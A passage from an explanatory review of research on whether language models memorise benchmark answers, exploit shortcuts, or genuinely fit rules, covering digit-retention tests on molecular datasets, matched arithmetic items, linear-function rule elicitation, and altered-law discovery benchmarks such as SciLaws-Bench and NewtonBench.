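A model that is only estimating may often get the first digit right, but its second digit is mostly luck and will match about 10% of the time, since there are ten possible digits. A model that has memorised the number will nearly always get the second and third digits right too. The test calculates m₂/m₁ and m₃/m₂, where m₁, m₂ and m₃ are the shares of predictions that match at least the first one, two and three digits. These ratios, called retention, should be near 10% for estimates and near 100% for memorised values.

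The researchers also needed to know that the test could detect memorisation without giving false positives. The positive controls were 41 standard atomic weights and 45 boiling points from Wikipedia, which the models had almost certainly seen. The negative control was a set of antiviral drug potencies released in 2025, after the models' training data ended. The table shows the combined results for all nine models, in percent.

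| Dataset | All three digits match | Second digit, if the first matches | Third digit, if the first two match | Median correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solubility | 0.33 | 10.8 | 12.2 | 78 |
| Lipophilicity | 0.33 | 11.6 | 11.0 | 39 |
| QM7 energy | 0.16 | 17.8 | 7.6 | 1 |
| Antiviral potency | 0.13 | 9.3 | 11.3 | 37 |
| Atomic weights | 95.9 | 99.9 | 97.7 | 100 |
| Boiling points | 42.2 | 81.7 | 83.8 | 88 |

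The results on the three benchmarks resemble those on data the models could not have seen, and are very different from those on memorised values. The only unusual figure is for QM7, where the second digit matched 17.8% of the time. QM7's energies cluster, so two values picked at random share a second digit 13.1% of the time. Most of the remaining excess comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the model had been remembering energies, the third digit should also have matched unusually often, and it did not.

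The solubility row is the most useful because the models' predictions were good but their digits were still at chance. A high correlation on a famous old dataset is therefore not by itself a sign of memorisation. The lipophilicity result counts against Busch and colleagues' suggestion that a score which collapses under blinding points to "contamination or shallow heuristics". Lipophilicity scores collapsed without any sign of stored values, and the models may have been using some knowledge of chemistry, which is neither contamination nor a shallow heuristic.

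The digit test detects only exact recall. If a model vaguely remembered that a compound's value is "about −2", the test would count its answer as an estimate. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) makes a similar point about economic forecasts, where evidence of memorisation sets only a lower limit on what a model has stored.

The test can also misclassify a calculation as a memory. In the drug problem, a model that derives 70.47 from the law matches every digit, as does one that remembers the number. Retention near 100% shows retrieval only when no available method could produce the number so precisely. This is true of measured solubilities but not of most of the sixty science problems.

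### Blinding a number the model already knows

Busch and colleagues used the same controls to check whether blinding stops retrieval. They gave the models about 30 examples from the boiling points or the atomic weights and asked for the rest. They used a plain prompt this time, because a model that reports a weighted average cannot also report a remembered number. The table gives the share of first-digit matches in which the second digit also matched.

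| Level | Boiling points (%) | Atomic weights (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 | 100 |
| 2 | 52 | 77 |
| 3 | 83 | 100 |
| 4 | 27 | 31 |
| 5 | 18 | not tested |
| 6 | 13 | not tested |

Hiding the property's name had almost no effect. Transforming the values had a large effect on some models but not on others. At Level 2, retention for boiling points fell to zero in GPT-5 mini but was still 79% in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

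Flash could manage this because two remembered values are enough to work out a straight-line transformation. Water boils at 100°C and ethanol at about 78°C. If the examples list them as 40 and 51, the rule must be y′ = 90 − 0.5y, and a model that remembers 80°C for benzene can answer 50. Neither strategy alone accounts for that answer, because it combines a remembered value with a rule fitted to the examples.

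This makes Levels 2 and 4 hard to use for comparing models. Stronger models are more likely to recognize what these levels hide, so a higher score could reflect better retrieval instead of better fitting. Only Level 6 brought every model down to roughly chance. At Level 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro was still slightly above chance, at 27%.

### A wider audit that did find retrieval

In September 2026, the same group published a larger audit, *Molecular Déjà Vu* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026), which looked for exact retrieval in 22 models on 12 molecular benchmarks. On five of the benchmarks, more than half of the models retrieved published values. On the other seven, retrieval appeared only in isolated combinations of model and dataset.

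This finding is compatible with the earlier result, though it seems to reverse it. The first study covered three benchmarks, and the audit found that retrieval depends heavily on the benchmark. Busch and colleagues had warned that their negative finding applied only to the models and datasets they tested. They suspected that retrieval depends on how the values were published, since boiling points appear as plain text on many web pages, while benchmark values mostly sit in separate data files.

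The amount of reasoning also differed. The first study's digit test asked for only a number. The audit ran the same questions at two reasoning levels and flagged retrieval 89% more often at the higher level than at the lowest. A test that discourages reasoning may therefore miss stored values that the model could retrieve with more reasoning.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found that models sometimes need to reason to recall ordinary facts too. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, first checking whether a model could complete the original passage and then asking about the fact in other ways. The best models had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly. With molecules, a model might use reasoning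 to work out that Cc1ccccc1 is toluene and then recall a value listed under that name, though neither study tested this.

Part of the increase could also come from calculation rather than retrieval. If any benchmark has values that a model can calculate exactly, more reasoning would produce more exact matches. Checking whether the increase is just as large for purely experimental measurements would help rule this out.

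The audit also weakens the case for Level 5 as a safeguard. The strongest models sometimes recognised disguised SMILES strings when the original values were beside them, the same combination that had not fully worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the researchers suppressed retrieval, the relative differences between the models' errors shrank. Some of the gap between models on these benchmarks therefore comes from differences in how much each has memorised.

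### Molecular weight and nonlinear targets

Since a model can undo a straight-line transformation, Busch and colleagues also tried one that is much harder to undo. They placed each solubility on a scale *u* from 0 to 1 and replaced it with

ỹ = 50 × (1 + sin 4πu).

The new target rises and falls twice across the range. Molecules at *u* = 1/8 and *u* = 5/8 both get a target value of 100, although their solubilities are far apart. The correlation between old and new values is −19%. At Level 6, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still scored between 63% and 70%. The nearest-neighbour method scored 49%, down from 81% with the straight-line version.

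That is good evidence that the models can fit an unfamiliar relation from 1,000 examples. The similar scores at Level 2 are less conclusive, because the molecules there are recognisable. A model with a rough idea of each one's solubility could use the examples to work out the wave, which would still be relying on its knowledge.

The idea of testing models with transformed targets came from Joe, Song and Chang (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Learning in Large Language Models for Molecular Property Regression*. They gave seven language models 56 transformed tasks. The models predicted molecular weight almost perfectly but did worse when the target was a nonlinear function of the original values. Conventional machine-learning methods lost less accuracy and overtook them. Joe and colleagues conclude that the language models had been using shortcuts in the text, which Busch and colleagues describe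 as cues like token counts.

Molecular weight, unlike solubility, follows an exact law, because it is the sum of the weights of the atoms. Ethanol, with two carbons, six hydrogens and one oxygen, has a molecular weight of 46.07. A model that applied this law perfectly could still fail the transformed task, because it would also have to work out from the examples what function had been applied to the weights. Telling the model the function would remove that second step, so a correct answer would mean it had the right weights.

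For this property the shortcut and the law are also very close. In a chain such as hexane, CCCCCC, each carbon and its two hydrogens add 14.03 to the weight, and the extra hydrogens at the two ends add another 2.02. A program that fitted a coefficient to the number of C's would produce the same numbers without using any information about atoms.

A molecule containing iodine would distinguish a model that applied the law from one that fitted the strings. Iodomethane is written with only two characters, CI, but weighs 141.9, while hexane has a longer string and weighs 86.2. If none of the examples contained iodine, a fit to the strings could not find the right coefficient for the letter I. A model that applied the law would use iodine's atomic weight, 126.9.

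## Arithmetic and linear rules where a shortcut gives the right answer

No short formula gives a molecule's solubility, so the molecular studies could not compare a model's answers with those of an exact law. Such a comparison is easy in arithmetic, where every expression has one correct value and changing one digit can make a shortcut give the wrong answer.

### A term that is always zero

In the expression 4×(1+3) − (4−4)×(5+2), the first term is 16 and the second is zero, because 4−4 is zero. A model that computes everything and a model that ignores the second term both answer 16. If (4−4) becomes (4−3), the second term is 7, so full calculation gives 9, while ignoring the second term still gives 16.

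A model can also check whether the first bracket is zero and skip the rest of the term only if it is, which saves work without risking a mistake.

| Method | Answer with (4−4) | Answer with (4−3) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute everything | 16 | 9 |
| Skip the second term if its first bracket is zero | 16 | 9 |
| Always skip the second term | 16 | 16 |

The changed expression reveals only the last method. That method is a form of example fitting, since a model would learn it from solved cases in which the second term happened to be zero. The other two methods follow the laws of arithmetic, and these answers don't show which of the two a model used.

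The expression comes from *Deeper Insights Without Updates* (Yin, He and colleagues, 2024), which compared two ways of teaching a model a task. For in-context learning, they put up to 32 solved examples in the prompt. For fine-tuning, they trained the model further on 1,600 examples, which changed its parameters.

Three other tasks also contained parts a solver could ignore. In one, a computer program calculates a value and never uses it. In another, a two-step route in a list of connections between cities is enough to show whether two of them are linked. In the last, one part of a logical expression determines the result, since anything joined to "or true" is true. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the study's seven open models, which had 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

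| Task | No examples | Examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 27.3 | 59.3 | 74.7 |
| Program output | 37.0 | 62.6 | 48.9 |
| City connections | 36.3 | 66.3 | 48.5 |
| Logic | 58.5 | 68.4 | 56.5 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that in-context learning captures hidden patterns much better than fine-tuning. In-context learning did better for all seven models on the last three tasks, but fine-tuning did better for four of the seven in arithmetic, sometimes by a wide margin. Yi-6B scored 88.2% after fine-tuning and 48.2% with examples in the prompt. For Qwen1.5-7B, adding examples lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 67.9%.

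These scores don't show which models used the shortcut, because every method in the first table gets the zero-term questions right. Some of the gains may also have nothing to do with the pattern. In the city task, the answer is always true or false, so guessing should score about 50% if the two answers are equally common. Three models scored only about 20% without examples, probably because they weren't answering in the expected form, a problem that examples would correct.

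The researchers found some evidence inside GPT-Neo-1.3B that the pattern mattered. They disrupted attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, and ranked them by how much the disruption changed the output. With 32 zero-term examples in the prompt, five of the top six heads were new. (The paper counts six, but one was already on the list.) With examples that lacked the pattern, only two were new, so having examples in the prompt doesn't fully explain the larger change. These results don't show whether the model was checking for zero or always skipping the term.

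Yin and colleagues also tested the models on questions without the zero term, while keeping it in the training data and the examples. They report that in-context learning exploited the pattern without harming general reasoning. If so, the models were probably not skipping the second term every time, since that would bring their accuracy close to zero. However, the paper shows the results only as scatter plots of accuracy, which don't show how many wrong answers matched the shortcut's answer. In the paper's sample pair, the bracket that should be zero is (4−1+5−6), which equals 2. The other samples are correct, so this may be only a misprint.

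### Stating a rule and using it

Another way to look for a shortcut is to ask the model for its rule and check whether its predictions follow that rule. *An Incomplete Loop* (Liu, Neubig and Andreas, 2024) did this with 40 linear functions *ax* + *b*, where *a* and *b* were whole numbers between −20 and 20. Each function had five test inputs, for a total of 200 questions, and each question included five examples. For instance, −10 gives −213, 4 gives 67 and 9 gives 167, so the rule is 20*x* − 13 and an input of 15 gives 287.

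The researchers compared three ways of making predictions. In the first, the model saw only the examples and had to give the output. In the second, it also saw the true function. In the third, the model proposed five functions from the examples, and a scoring step selected one for it to apply. The researchers tested GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and two sizes of Llama 2.

GPT-4-turbo got 30% right from the examples alone and 96% right with the true function. When it proposed functions, their two coefficients correlated with the true ones at 0.91 and 0.85, and the proposals selected at the end were consistently correct. So the model could find the rule and apply it, but usually failed when asked only for a number. Errors in applying the rule cannot explain most of these failures, because the model made few errors when it had the function.

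A likely reason is that the model had little room to write out its steps. It has to calculate (167 − 67)/(9 − 4) = 20 and then 67 − 20×4 = −13 to find the rule, before it can work out 20×15 − 13. The examples-only prompt asked for the output without asking for any steps, so the model may have estimated an answer instead. A stated rule therefore shows what a model can work out when asked for the rule, but the model may not use that rule when asked for a prediction.

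For GPT-3.5-turbo, stating the right function and predicting the right output from examples were almost uncorrelated (0.0013). This is surprising even if the model uses separate methods for the two tasks, because small coefficients should make both easier. But the correlation would be imprecise if the model rarely succeeded at one of them.

In the reverse case, the model states the wrong rule but predicts correctly, which is easy to mistake for hidden knowledge of the right rule. If it states 19*x* + 2, for example, that rule also gives 287 at *x* = 15, because its line crosses the correct one there. Testing a second input would expose the difference. A model can also predict correctly without having any coefficients. If the examples include 267 at *x* = 14 and 307 at *x* = 16, averaging the two outputs gives 287. *Re-examining learning linear functions in context* (2024) distinguishes learning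 to predict a function's outputs from learning to recover *a* and *b*, and reports strong evidence that the transformers it tested did only the first.

Comparing each prediction with the model's stated rule is therefore more useful than checking only whether either is correct. A model that states 18*x* + 5 and predicts 275 for *x* = 15 is wrong about the function, but its prediction follows from its rule. If it instead states the correct rule, 20*x* − 13, and still predicts 275, the rule doesn't account for the prediction, because it gives 287.

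Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with coloured-grid puzzles in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They asked for the rule and the answer in the same response, and the two agreed in over 90% of the cases they checked. But about 27% of the correct grids from OpenAI's o3 came with a rule that was wrong or wasn't the one the puzzle's designers intended.

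In one puzzle, the intended rule was to return the middle colour in a row. The prompt represented colours as digits. Claude Sonnet 4 found the least frequent digits and returned the second smallest, which happened to be the right answer. Changing which digit stands for which colour could make the two rules give different answers. When o3 saw the puzzles as images, it stated the intended rule in 40.0% of cases but produced the right grid in 29.2%, so accuracy can also understate what a model has worked out.

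### Equal accuracy, different boundaries

With enough of a model's predictions, researchers can work out its rule without asking the model to state it. In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected 10,000 predictions for each set of examples. The task was to sort pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99 into two classes with meaningless names, "Baz" and "Rud".

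On a grid with the first number along the bottom and the second up the side, a straight line separates the classes. The model has to learn the line's angle. At 0° only the second number matters, at 90° only the first, and at 45° the question is roughly which number is larger. Llama 3 8B learned from up to 200 examples of each class, either in the prompt or by fine-tuning on the same examples. The researchers then tested every pair on the grid and calculated four measures:

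- accuracy, the share of pairs in the right class
- smoothness, which falls when predictions differ from those for neighbouring pairs
- confidence, the probability the model gives to its preferred label
- inferred angle, the angle of a straight boundary fitted to the model's own predictions

Prompting with examples and fine-tuning gave similar accuracy but different predictions. With few examples in the prompt, the model tended to extend a label along the row or column of a number it had already seen. It also favoured the diagonal. The inferred angle was too large when the true angle was 30° and too small when it was 60°, as we would expect if the model was partly just comparing the two numbers. The fine-tuned model favoured the diagonal less and was more confident.

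Accuracy is not very sensitive to this kind of shortcut. Suppose the true boundary passes through the centre of the grid at 30°. A model that only checks which number is larger would still classify about 89% of the pairs correctly, but its inferred angle would be 45°, which is off by 15°.

Like the average errors on medical costs, though, the angle is a summary that can hide a mixture of strategies. It also does not show the extension along rows and columns. It therefore helps to map all the predictions, as *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2024) did earlier.

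The order of the examples created another shortcut. When the examples strictly alternated between the two classes, the model gave every pair it was asked to label the class that came next, even if the prompt had already shown that pair with the other label. Longer repeating patterns had little or no effect.

Qwen3-8B and two Gemma 3 models showed the same tendencies towards rows, columns and the diagonal as Llama. Inside Llama, fine-tuning made the activations for each class cluster together by the middle layers, while in-context learning preserved more of the differences between inputs. Confavreux and colleagues note that this is only a correlation.

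### Building matched items

The zero-term expression suggests a general design in which each pair of test items has an "agree" item, where full calculation and the shortcut give the same answer, and a "disagree" item, where they don't. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) used the same idea for text. The labels in its examples fitted both the sentiment and the topic, and the test cases that followed had sentiment and topic in conflict.

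Suppose a model uses the shortcut in a share *r* of cases and never makes a mistake with it. In the rest it calculates fully and succeeds with probability *p*. Then

accuracy on agree items = *r* + (1 − *r*)*p*

accuracy on disagree items = (1 − *r*)*p*

and the gap between them is *r*. If *r* is 30% and *p* is 80%, the model scores 86% on agree items and 56% on disagree items. The gap measures reliance on the shortcut however good the model is at arithmetic, but only if *p* is the same for both kinds of item. If full calculation succeeds 80% of the time on agree items and 70% on disagree items, a model that never uses the shortcut still has a gap of 10 points.

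The zero-term task doesn't meet this condition. If a model calculates 5+2 as 8, it still gets the correct answer, 16, when the bracket in front is (4−4), because zero times 8 is zero. When that bracket is (4−3), the same error gives 8 instead of 9. Such errors don't change the answer on agree items, so even a model that does the full calculation scores higher on them.

A shortcut that gives the right answer also interferes with tests that alter an intermediate step to see whether the answer changes. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (Wang, Alazali and Zhong, 2026) used such a test on small transformers, including on problems that end by multiplying by zero. On those problems the answer should stay at zero whatever the intermediate step contains, so an unchanged answer doesn't show that the model skipped the step.

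A better pair would replace the zero with a cancellation. For example, 4×(1+3) − (4−3)×(5+2) + 7 equals 16, and changing the final 7 to 5 gives 14. Ignoring everything after the first term gives 16 for both. Both versions need the same operations, and a mistake in 5+2 now makes both answers wrong.

In the boundary task, agree and disagree items can also be closely matched for difficulty. If the true line is at 30° through the centre, the pair (90, 80) is a disagree item because it lies between that line and the diagonal, while (96, 69) is an agree item. Both are about six units from the true line, so neither should be much harder to classify than the other.

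Writing a matched question without a shortcut is harder than it looks. In *SenseMath*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 4,800 arithmetic questions in matched versions, some with a valid shortcut and some without. One sample question asks for 98×34, which is easy to work out as 100×34 − 2×34. Its control, 47×40, doesn't need that trick but is also easy, since 47×4 is 188 and the solver only has to add a zero. Another control, 33×87, is supposed to prevent solvers from eliminating any of the four options, but the answer must end in 1, which rules out two of them.

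Their results still show why controls are useful. A prompt encouraging mental shortcuts raised GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy by 9 points both on questions with a strong shortcut and on the controls, so the prompt must have helped in some way other than through shortcuts.

Human judgments of difficulty are also an unreliable basis for matching. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) changes a mathematics problem in two ways, making a simple version that the same method still solves and a hard version that needs a more difficult method. Models sometimes solved the hard version but failed both the original and the simple one, though in under 10% of cases for each model. A better approach is to measure difficulty directly, by giving the same test items after examples in which the second term takes many different values. If the gap is 40 points after examples where that term is zero and 10 points after the varied examples,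 difficulty accounts for about 10 points, and the other 30 come from having seen the pattern.

Another option is to make the disagree item easier, as with the altered riddles. For example, *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) changes the famous puzzle of finding a counterfeit coin among 12 so that all 12 are counterfeit. The new version is easier, so added difficulty can't explain a model's failure on it. However, these puzzles were written under instructions to keep changing them until large models got them wrong, so they show that such failures exist but not how common they are.

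A model may also reinterpret a surprising change to a problem instead of applying it as written. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025), a reasoning model was told that a pair of rabbits was permanently infertile, but it treated the infertility as temporary and gave the familiar Fibonacci growth.

A disagree item of equal difficulty may still be unfamiliar, because it doesn't look like the examples. Yin and colleagues gave Qwen1.5-1.8B zero-term expressions with more terms and larger numbers than those it had learned from. Accuracy fell from 63.4% to 34.5% with examples in the prompt, and from 89.9% to 32.1% after fine-tuning. When the examples or training data also had more terms and larger numbers, accuracy returned to 62.3% and 88.2%, so the new expressions were hardly harder in themselves. Their unfamiliarity was enough to cause a large drop, even though the pattern still held.

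A paired test therefore needs some agree items that are unusual in another way, such as having longer expressions. If accuracy falls as much on these as on the disagree items, the gap is not evidence of a shortcut.

As in the drug problem, the wrong answers provide a further check. For 4×(1+3) − (4−3)×(5+2), an answer of 16 suggests the shortcut, while 23 suggests a sign error. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) reports a "shortcut rate", the share of test answers that match what the shortcut would give after the researchers have broken the pattern. In one of its tests, models trained to write out their steps could get the training answers by copying a value from earlier in the text. When copying stopped working, their accuracy was 7.0%, and 92.7% of their answers were the copied value. In another test, accuracy was 1.0% and the shortcut rate was 79.7%, so about a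 fifth of the answers were wrong in some other way.

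## Discovering scientific laws: remembered or fitted

When a model answers with an equation instead of a number, researchers can see the rule without having to infer it, and can check its prediction for any input. However, the equation doesn't show where it came from. If the law has been published, a model may write the same formula whether it remembers the law or fits the data well.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) tried to distinguish remembering a law from fitting one to data, using a benchmark called SciLaws-Bench. It has 118 problems from six disciplines, based on 381 papers and about 8 million data points. The problems come from current research, not textbooks. One concerns how much carbon dioxide a porous material takes up at a given pressure, and another concerns how strongly a crystal bends light of different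 wavelengths.

### Real data and altered laws

Each problem has two versions. In the real version, the model receives published data and must find a formula that predicts data it hasn't seen.

In the parallel version, the model starts with no data and chooses inputs to send to a simulator, which calculates the outputs from a hidden law. The hidden law is a published formula with a change to its structure, such as an extra term. Its constants come from a fit to the real data, and the simulator adds noise that resembles the scatter in those data. A model that only remembers the published formula will miss the change.

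Huang and colleagues keep three scores separate, given here out of 100:

- Fit measures how well a formula predicts the unseen real data. A score of 50 ties with the best published formula and 100 is perfect. On tasks scored by prediction error, halving the published formula's error gives 75.
- Validity is the share of scientific checks that the formula passes, such as never predicting a negative amount. A formula that hides a lookup table or too many fitted constants gets zero.
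- Structure measures how much of the hidden law the model recovers in the parallel version. The right variables or general trend earn 25, the published formula 50, most of the added terms 75 and the complete law 100.

Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, judged validity and structure. On 135 structure scores, it agreed exactly with the consensus of five experts 66.7% of the time and was within one level 98.5% of the time. The average structure scores are therefore more reliable than the counts of completely recovered laws, which depend on whether the judge gave a 75 or a 100.

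### Writing the formula before seeing the data

Huang and colleagues measured memory with a cold-recall audit. They gave each model the name of the quantity to predict, along with the names, units, descriptions and typical ranges of the inputs, but no data. They then asked it five times for the standard formula. They counted the formula as recalled if at least three attempts had the same structure as the best published formula, even if the constants differed.

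All fourteen models recalled the formula for 11 of the tasks, only some did for 61, and none did for 46. Across all models and tasks, the recall rate was 31.7%. Ten OpenAI models also took the same test on AI Feynman, a collection of textbook physics equations. They recalled 58.8% of those equations but only 28.3% of the formulas in SciLaws-Bench.

A model may still remember a formula that it fails to recall in this test. For one of the carbon dioxide tasks, no model recalled the reference formula. But when GPT-5.5 saw the data, it immediately fitted four established equations, which its code labelled by name: Langmuir, Freundlich, Sips and Tóth. It submitted the Tóth equation and scored 53 for fit, slightly better than the reference. The model had remembered several laws and used the data to choose one.

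### What recall helps with

The table compares the tasks that every model recalled with those that none did. The figures are percentages, averaged over the fourteen models.

| Result | Recalled by all (11 tasks) | Recalled by none (46 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Real data: beats the published formula | 12 | 36 |
| Real data: roughly ties with it | 49 | 16 |
| Altered law: recovers at least the published form | 92 | 61 |
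| Altered law: recovers the complete law | 12–13 | 12–13 |

Models beat the published formula three times as often when no model had recalled it. Remembering a formula may make a model less likely to look for a better one, but famous formulas may also be harder to improve. On a task about the Earth's gravity, for instance, GPT-5.5 recalled the Somigliana formula and tied with the reference. The standard model of the Earth defines normal gravity by that formula, so there was almost nothing to improve.

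With the altered laws, recall was associated with finding the published part but not the new part. For example, all fourteen models recovered the Beer–Lambert law, which relates the light a solution absorbs to its concentration, but none found the complete altered version.

The last two rows also weakly suggest that familiarity with a formula makes the complete law harder to find. Among attempts that recovered the published form, about one in seven went on to find the complete law when all the models had recalled the formula, compared with one in five when none had. A model that recognises a formula may stop searching too early. But the comparison includes only 11 familiar tasks, and their added terms may have been harder to find.

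Differences in memory don't explain which models did best on the altered laws.

| Model | Formulas recalled (%) | Fit | Validity | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 33.9 | 51.3 | 82.9 | 72.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.1 | 48.9 | 80.8 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.7 | 50.1 | 81.8 | 58.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 31.4 | 44.0 | 81.3 | 49.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.3 | 20.6 | 56.0 | 33.5 |

GPT-6 and GPT-5.5 recalled about the same share of formulas, but GPT-6 scored 14 points higher on structure. GPT-6 recovered the complete altered law on 42% of all tasks and on 39% of the tasks whose published formula no model had recalled. GPT-4o-mini never recovered a complete law.

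### A good fit to the wrong law

Gold nuclei capture neutrons much more readily at certain energies, called resonances. On a task about this, Qwen3.7-Max submitted the best-fitting formula of all the models, with a fit score of 73, but it included a second resonance near 47 electronvolts that isn't in the data. The formula passed only two of the five validity checks and failed the check for lookup tables and excess constants, so its validity score was zero. A false peak can reduce the average error if its edges correct the curve elsewhere, or if few of the test points lie near it.

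A valid formula can also fit badly. In a task about how electric charge is distributed inside a proton, the models received measurements for input values up to 1.83 and were tested on values from 2.07 to 5.85. GPT-5.4-mini tried six kinds of formula, and all had a typical error of about 0.012 on the measurements it received, but their predictions at 5.85 ranged from 0.09 to 1.02. The formula it chose passed every validity check but scored 44 for fit. Eight of the fourteen models scored zero for fit on this task, and seven of those eight had perfect validity.

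Huang and colleagues compared 9,279 pairs of formulas that different models had submitted for the same task and that had different fit scores. The formula with the better fit score also had the better validity score in 53.6% of pairs, counting each tie in validity as half a pair. If the two scores were unrelated, the figure would be 50%. It rose to 66.4% when the fit scores differed by at least 40 points.

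Ties pull this figure towards 50%, so the two scores didn't necessarily contradict each other in the other 46.4% of pairs. If half of the pairs tied on validity, for example, the better-fitting formula would be more valid in 28.6% of all pairs and less valid in 21.4%. With or without ties, a slightly better fit is hardly any evidence that a formula is more scientifically sound.

### Carbon dioxide and crystals

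GPT-5.5's results on two problems show how little the fit to real data reveals about recovery of an altered law.

| Problem | Fit to real data | Structure of the altered law |
|---|---|---|
| Keeling curve | 78 | 25 |
| Sellmeier dispersion | 21 | 100 |

The Keeling curve is the record of carbon dioxide in the air above Hawaii since 1958. On the real data, GPT-5.5 combined a cubic trend with three seasonal cycles and beat a published formula with 12 constants. In the parallel version, carbon dioxide followed an exponential law, A + B·exp(k(t − T₀)). GPT-5.5 fitted an exponential and a quadratic to its measurements, then submitted the quadratic.

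The two curves are hard to tell apart over the years the model could query. An exponential that matches GPT-5.5's quadratic in 1958, 1992 and 2026 stays within 1.3 parts per million of it throughout that period. By 2100, the exponential reaches 843 parts per million and the quadratic 695. But the simulator changed any date after 2026 to 2026, so the model could not test the years that would have separated the curves most clearly. The model had thought of the right kind of law, so a failure of memory doesn't explain its mistake.

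Sellmeier dispersion describes how a crystal's refractive index *n* depends on the wavelength of light, λ. On the real data, GPT-5.5 submitted a series that predicted worse than the best published formula. In the parallel version, it tried several kinds of formula and recovered the whole hidden law:

n² = A + B/(λ² − C) + Dλ².

The altered law was probably not new to the model, although finding it looks like a discovery. Suppliers of optical crystals use the same form for beta barium borate, and GPT-5.5 described it in a code comment as "Sellmeier plus IR term". Because changing one published formula can produce another, researchers could run the cold-recall audit on the hidden laws as well as on the formulas they came from.

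### Other ways to alter a law

*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) alters 12 familiar laws of physics by changing their exponents and operations. In one version of gravity, the force falls with distance to the power of 1.5 instead of 2. Each of the 108 altered laws appears alone and inside two more complicated systems, which makes 324 tasks. The model has to design its own experiments.

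In a sample run on the altered law of gravity, GPT-4.1 began with the textbook inverse-square law and divided each measured force by the predicted one. The ratios would have been constant if the textbook law held, but they ranged from 1 to 31.6. Under the altered law, the ratio is the square root of the distance, which is 31.6 at a distance of 1,000. The model then wrote a program that tried 71 exponents and found the correct one, 1.5. It took the general form of the law from memory and the exponent from the data, so success on an altered law can still depend partly on memory.

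In *LLM-SRBench*, Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used two other designs. For 111 problems, they rearranged a known law to solve for a different variable, such as an oscillator's mass instead of its energy. For the other 128, they combined familiar terms with invented ones. A chemical reaction, for example, might have an ordinary rate term plus kA²/(1 + βA⁴), where A is the concentration.

A simple way to check these designs is to ask for the law without providing data.

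| Design | Change to the law | Highest accuracy without data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-SRBench, rearranged | Same law, solved for another variable | 35.1 |
| LLM-SRBench, invented terms | Known terms plus new ones | 4.5 |
| NewtonBench | Different exponents or operations | 0 |

Rearranging a law is a weak control. Shojaee and colleagues had removed the problems that a language model could solve without data, and the three models they tested then got at most 7.2% right. But when Zheng and colleagues later gave the problems to stronger models, GPT-4.1 solved 35.1% from memory and algebra. The best system in the original study solved only 31.5%, even with the data. Removing the problems that one model has memorised therefore doesn't ensure that later models can't solve the rest without data.

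The zero for NewtonBench comes from only three models, the strongest being GPT-4.1, but it still shows that recalling the textbook law was not enough. Even when told that the law had changed, GPT-4.1 answered with an inverse-cube law of gravity, while the true law squared the product of the masses and had a distance exponent of 1.5.

The scores on LLM-SRBench are now mostly of historical interest, since they come from models such as GPT-4o-mini. With data, the best scores on problems with invented terms were between 10% and 28%, depending on the subject. On NewtonBench, GPT-5 led the 2025 results with 75.9%. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), published in November, has the latest results, which cover three smaller models. These scored between 37.7% and 66.5% with a simple agent, and between 53.0% and 72.1% with a method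 that tracks hypotheses and evidence.

Larger models have also struggled with altered physics. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven frontier models in simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws of motion. The strongest models passed only half of the worlds and consistently failed when they had to uncover hidden structure.

### Memory or a harder search

A model may fail on an altered law because that law is harder to find than the original, and this seems to be the main problem in NewtonBench. Such a failure therefore doesn't prove that the model was relying on memory.

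The clearest evidence comes from placing the same laws in different systems. GPT-5 recovered 87.5% of the most heavily altered laws when they appeared alone, 64.6% in the simpler of two larger systems, and 40.3% in the more complex one. The laws were equally far from the textbook versions in all three cases, so their unfamiliarity cannot explain the drop. In the larger systems, the model had to work out the hidden quantity from indirect measurements, which made the search harder.

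PySR, a program with no memory of physics, shows a similar decline as the laws themselves get harder. It searches for formulas by repeatedly modifying candidates and keeping those that fit the data well. On altered laws for the speed of sound, it recovered 83.3% of the easy ones, 25.0% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. Since PySR has no textbook law to recall, the hard laws must be harder for it to find from data.

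Memory can still determine which wrong answer a model gives. Zheng and colleagues describe two runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash on a task about heat. The textbook law is Q = mcΔT, but the hidden law raised *c* to the power of 2.5. In the run without a programming tool, the model worked out the exponent from the fact that doubling *c* multiplied the heat by about 5.7, and it submitted the right law.

With the tool, the model first tested the textbook law and saw that it didn't fit. It then tried whole-number exponents, ran out of turns without finding a law that fit, and went back to the textbook law, which it called the most "universally recognized form". The model had used the data to reject the law, but researchers who looked only at its final answer would conclude that it had ignored the data. These are two selected runs, so they don't show how often this happens.

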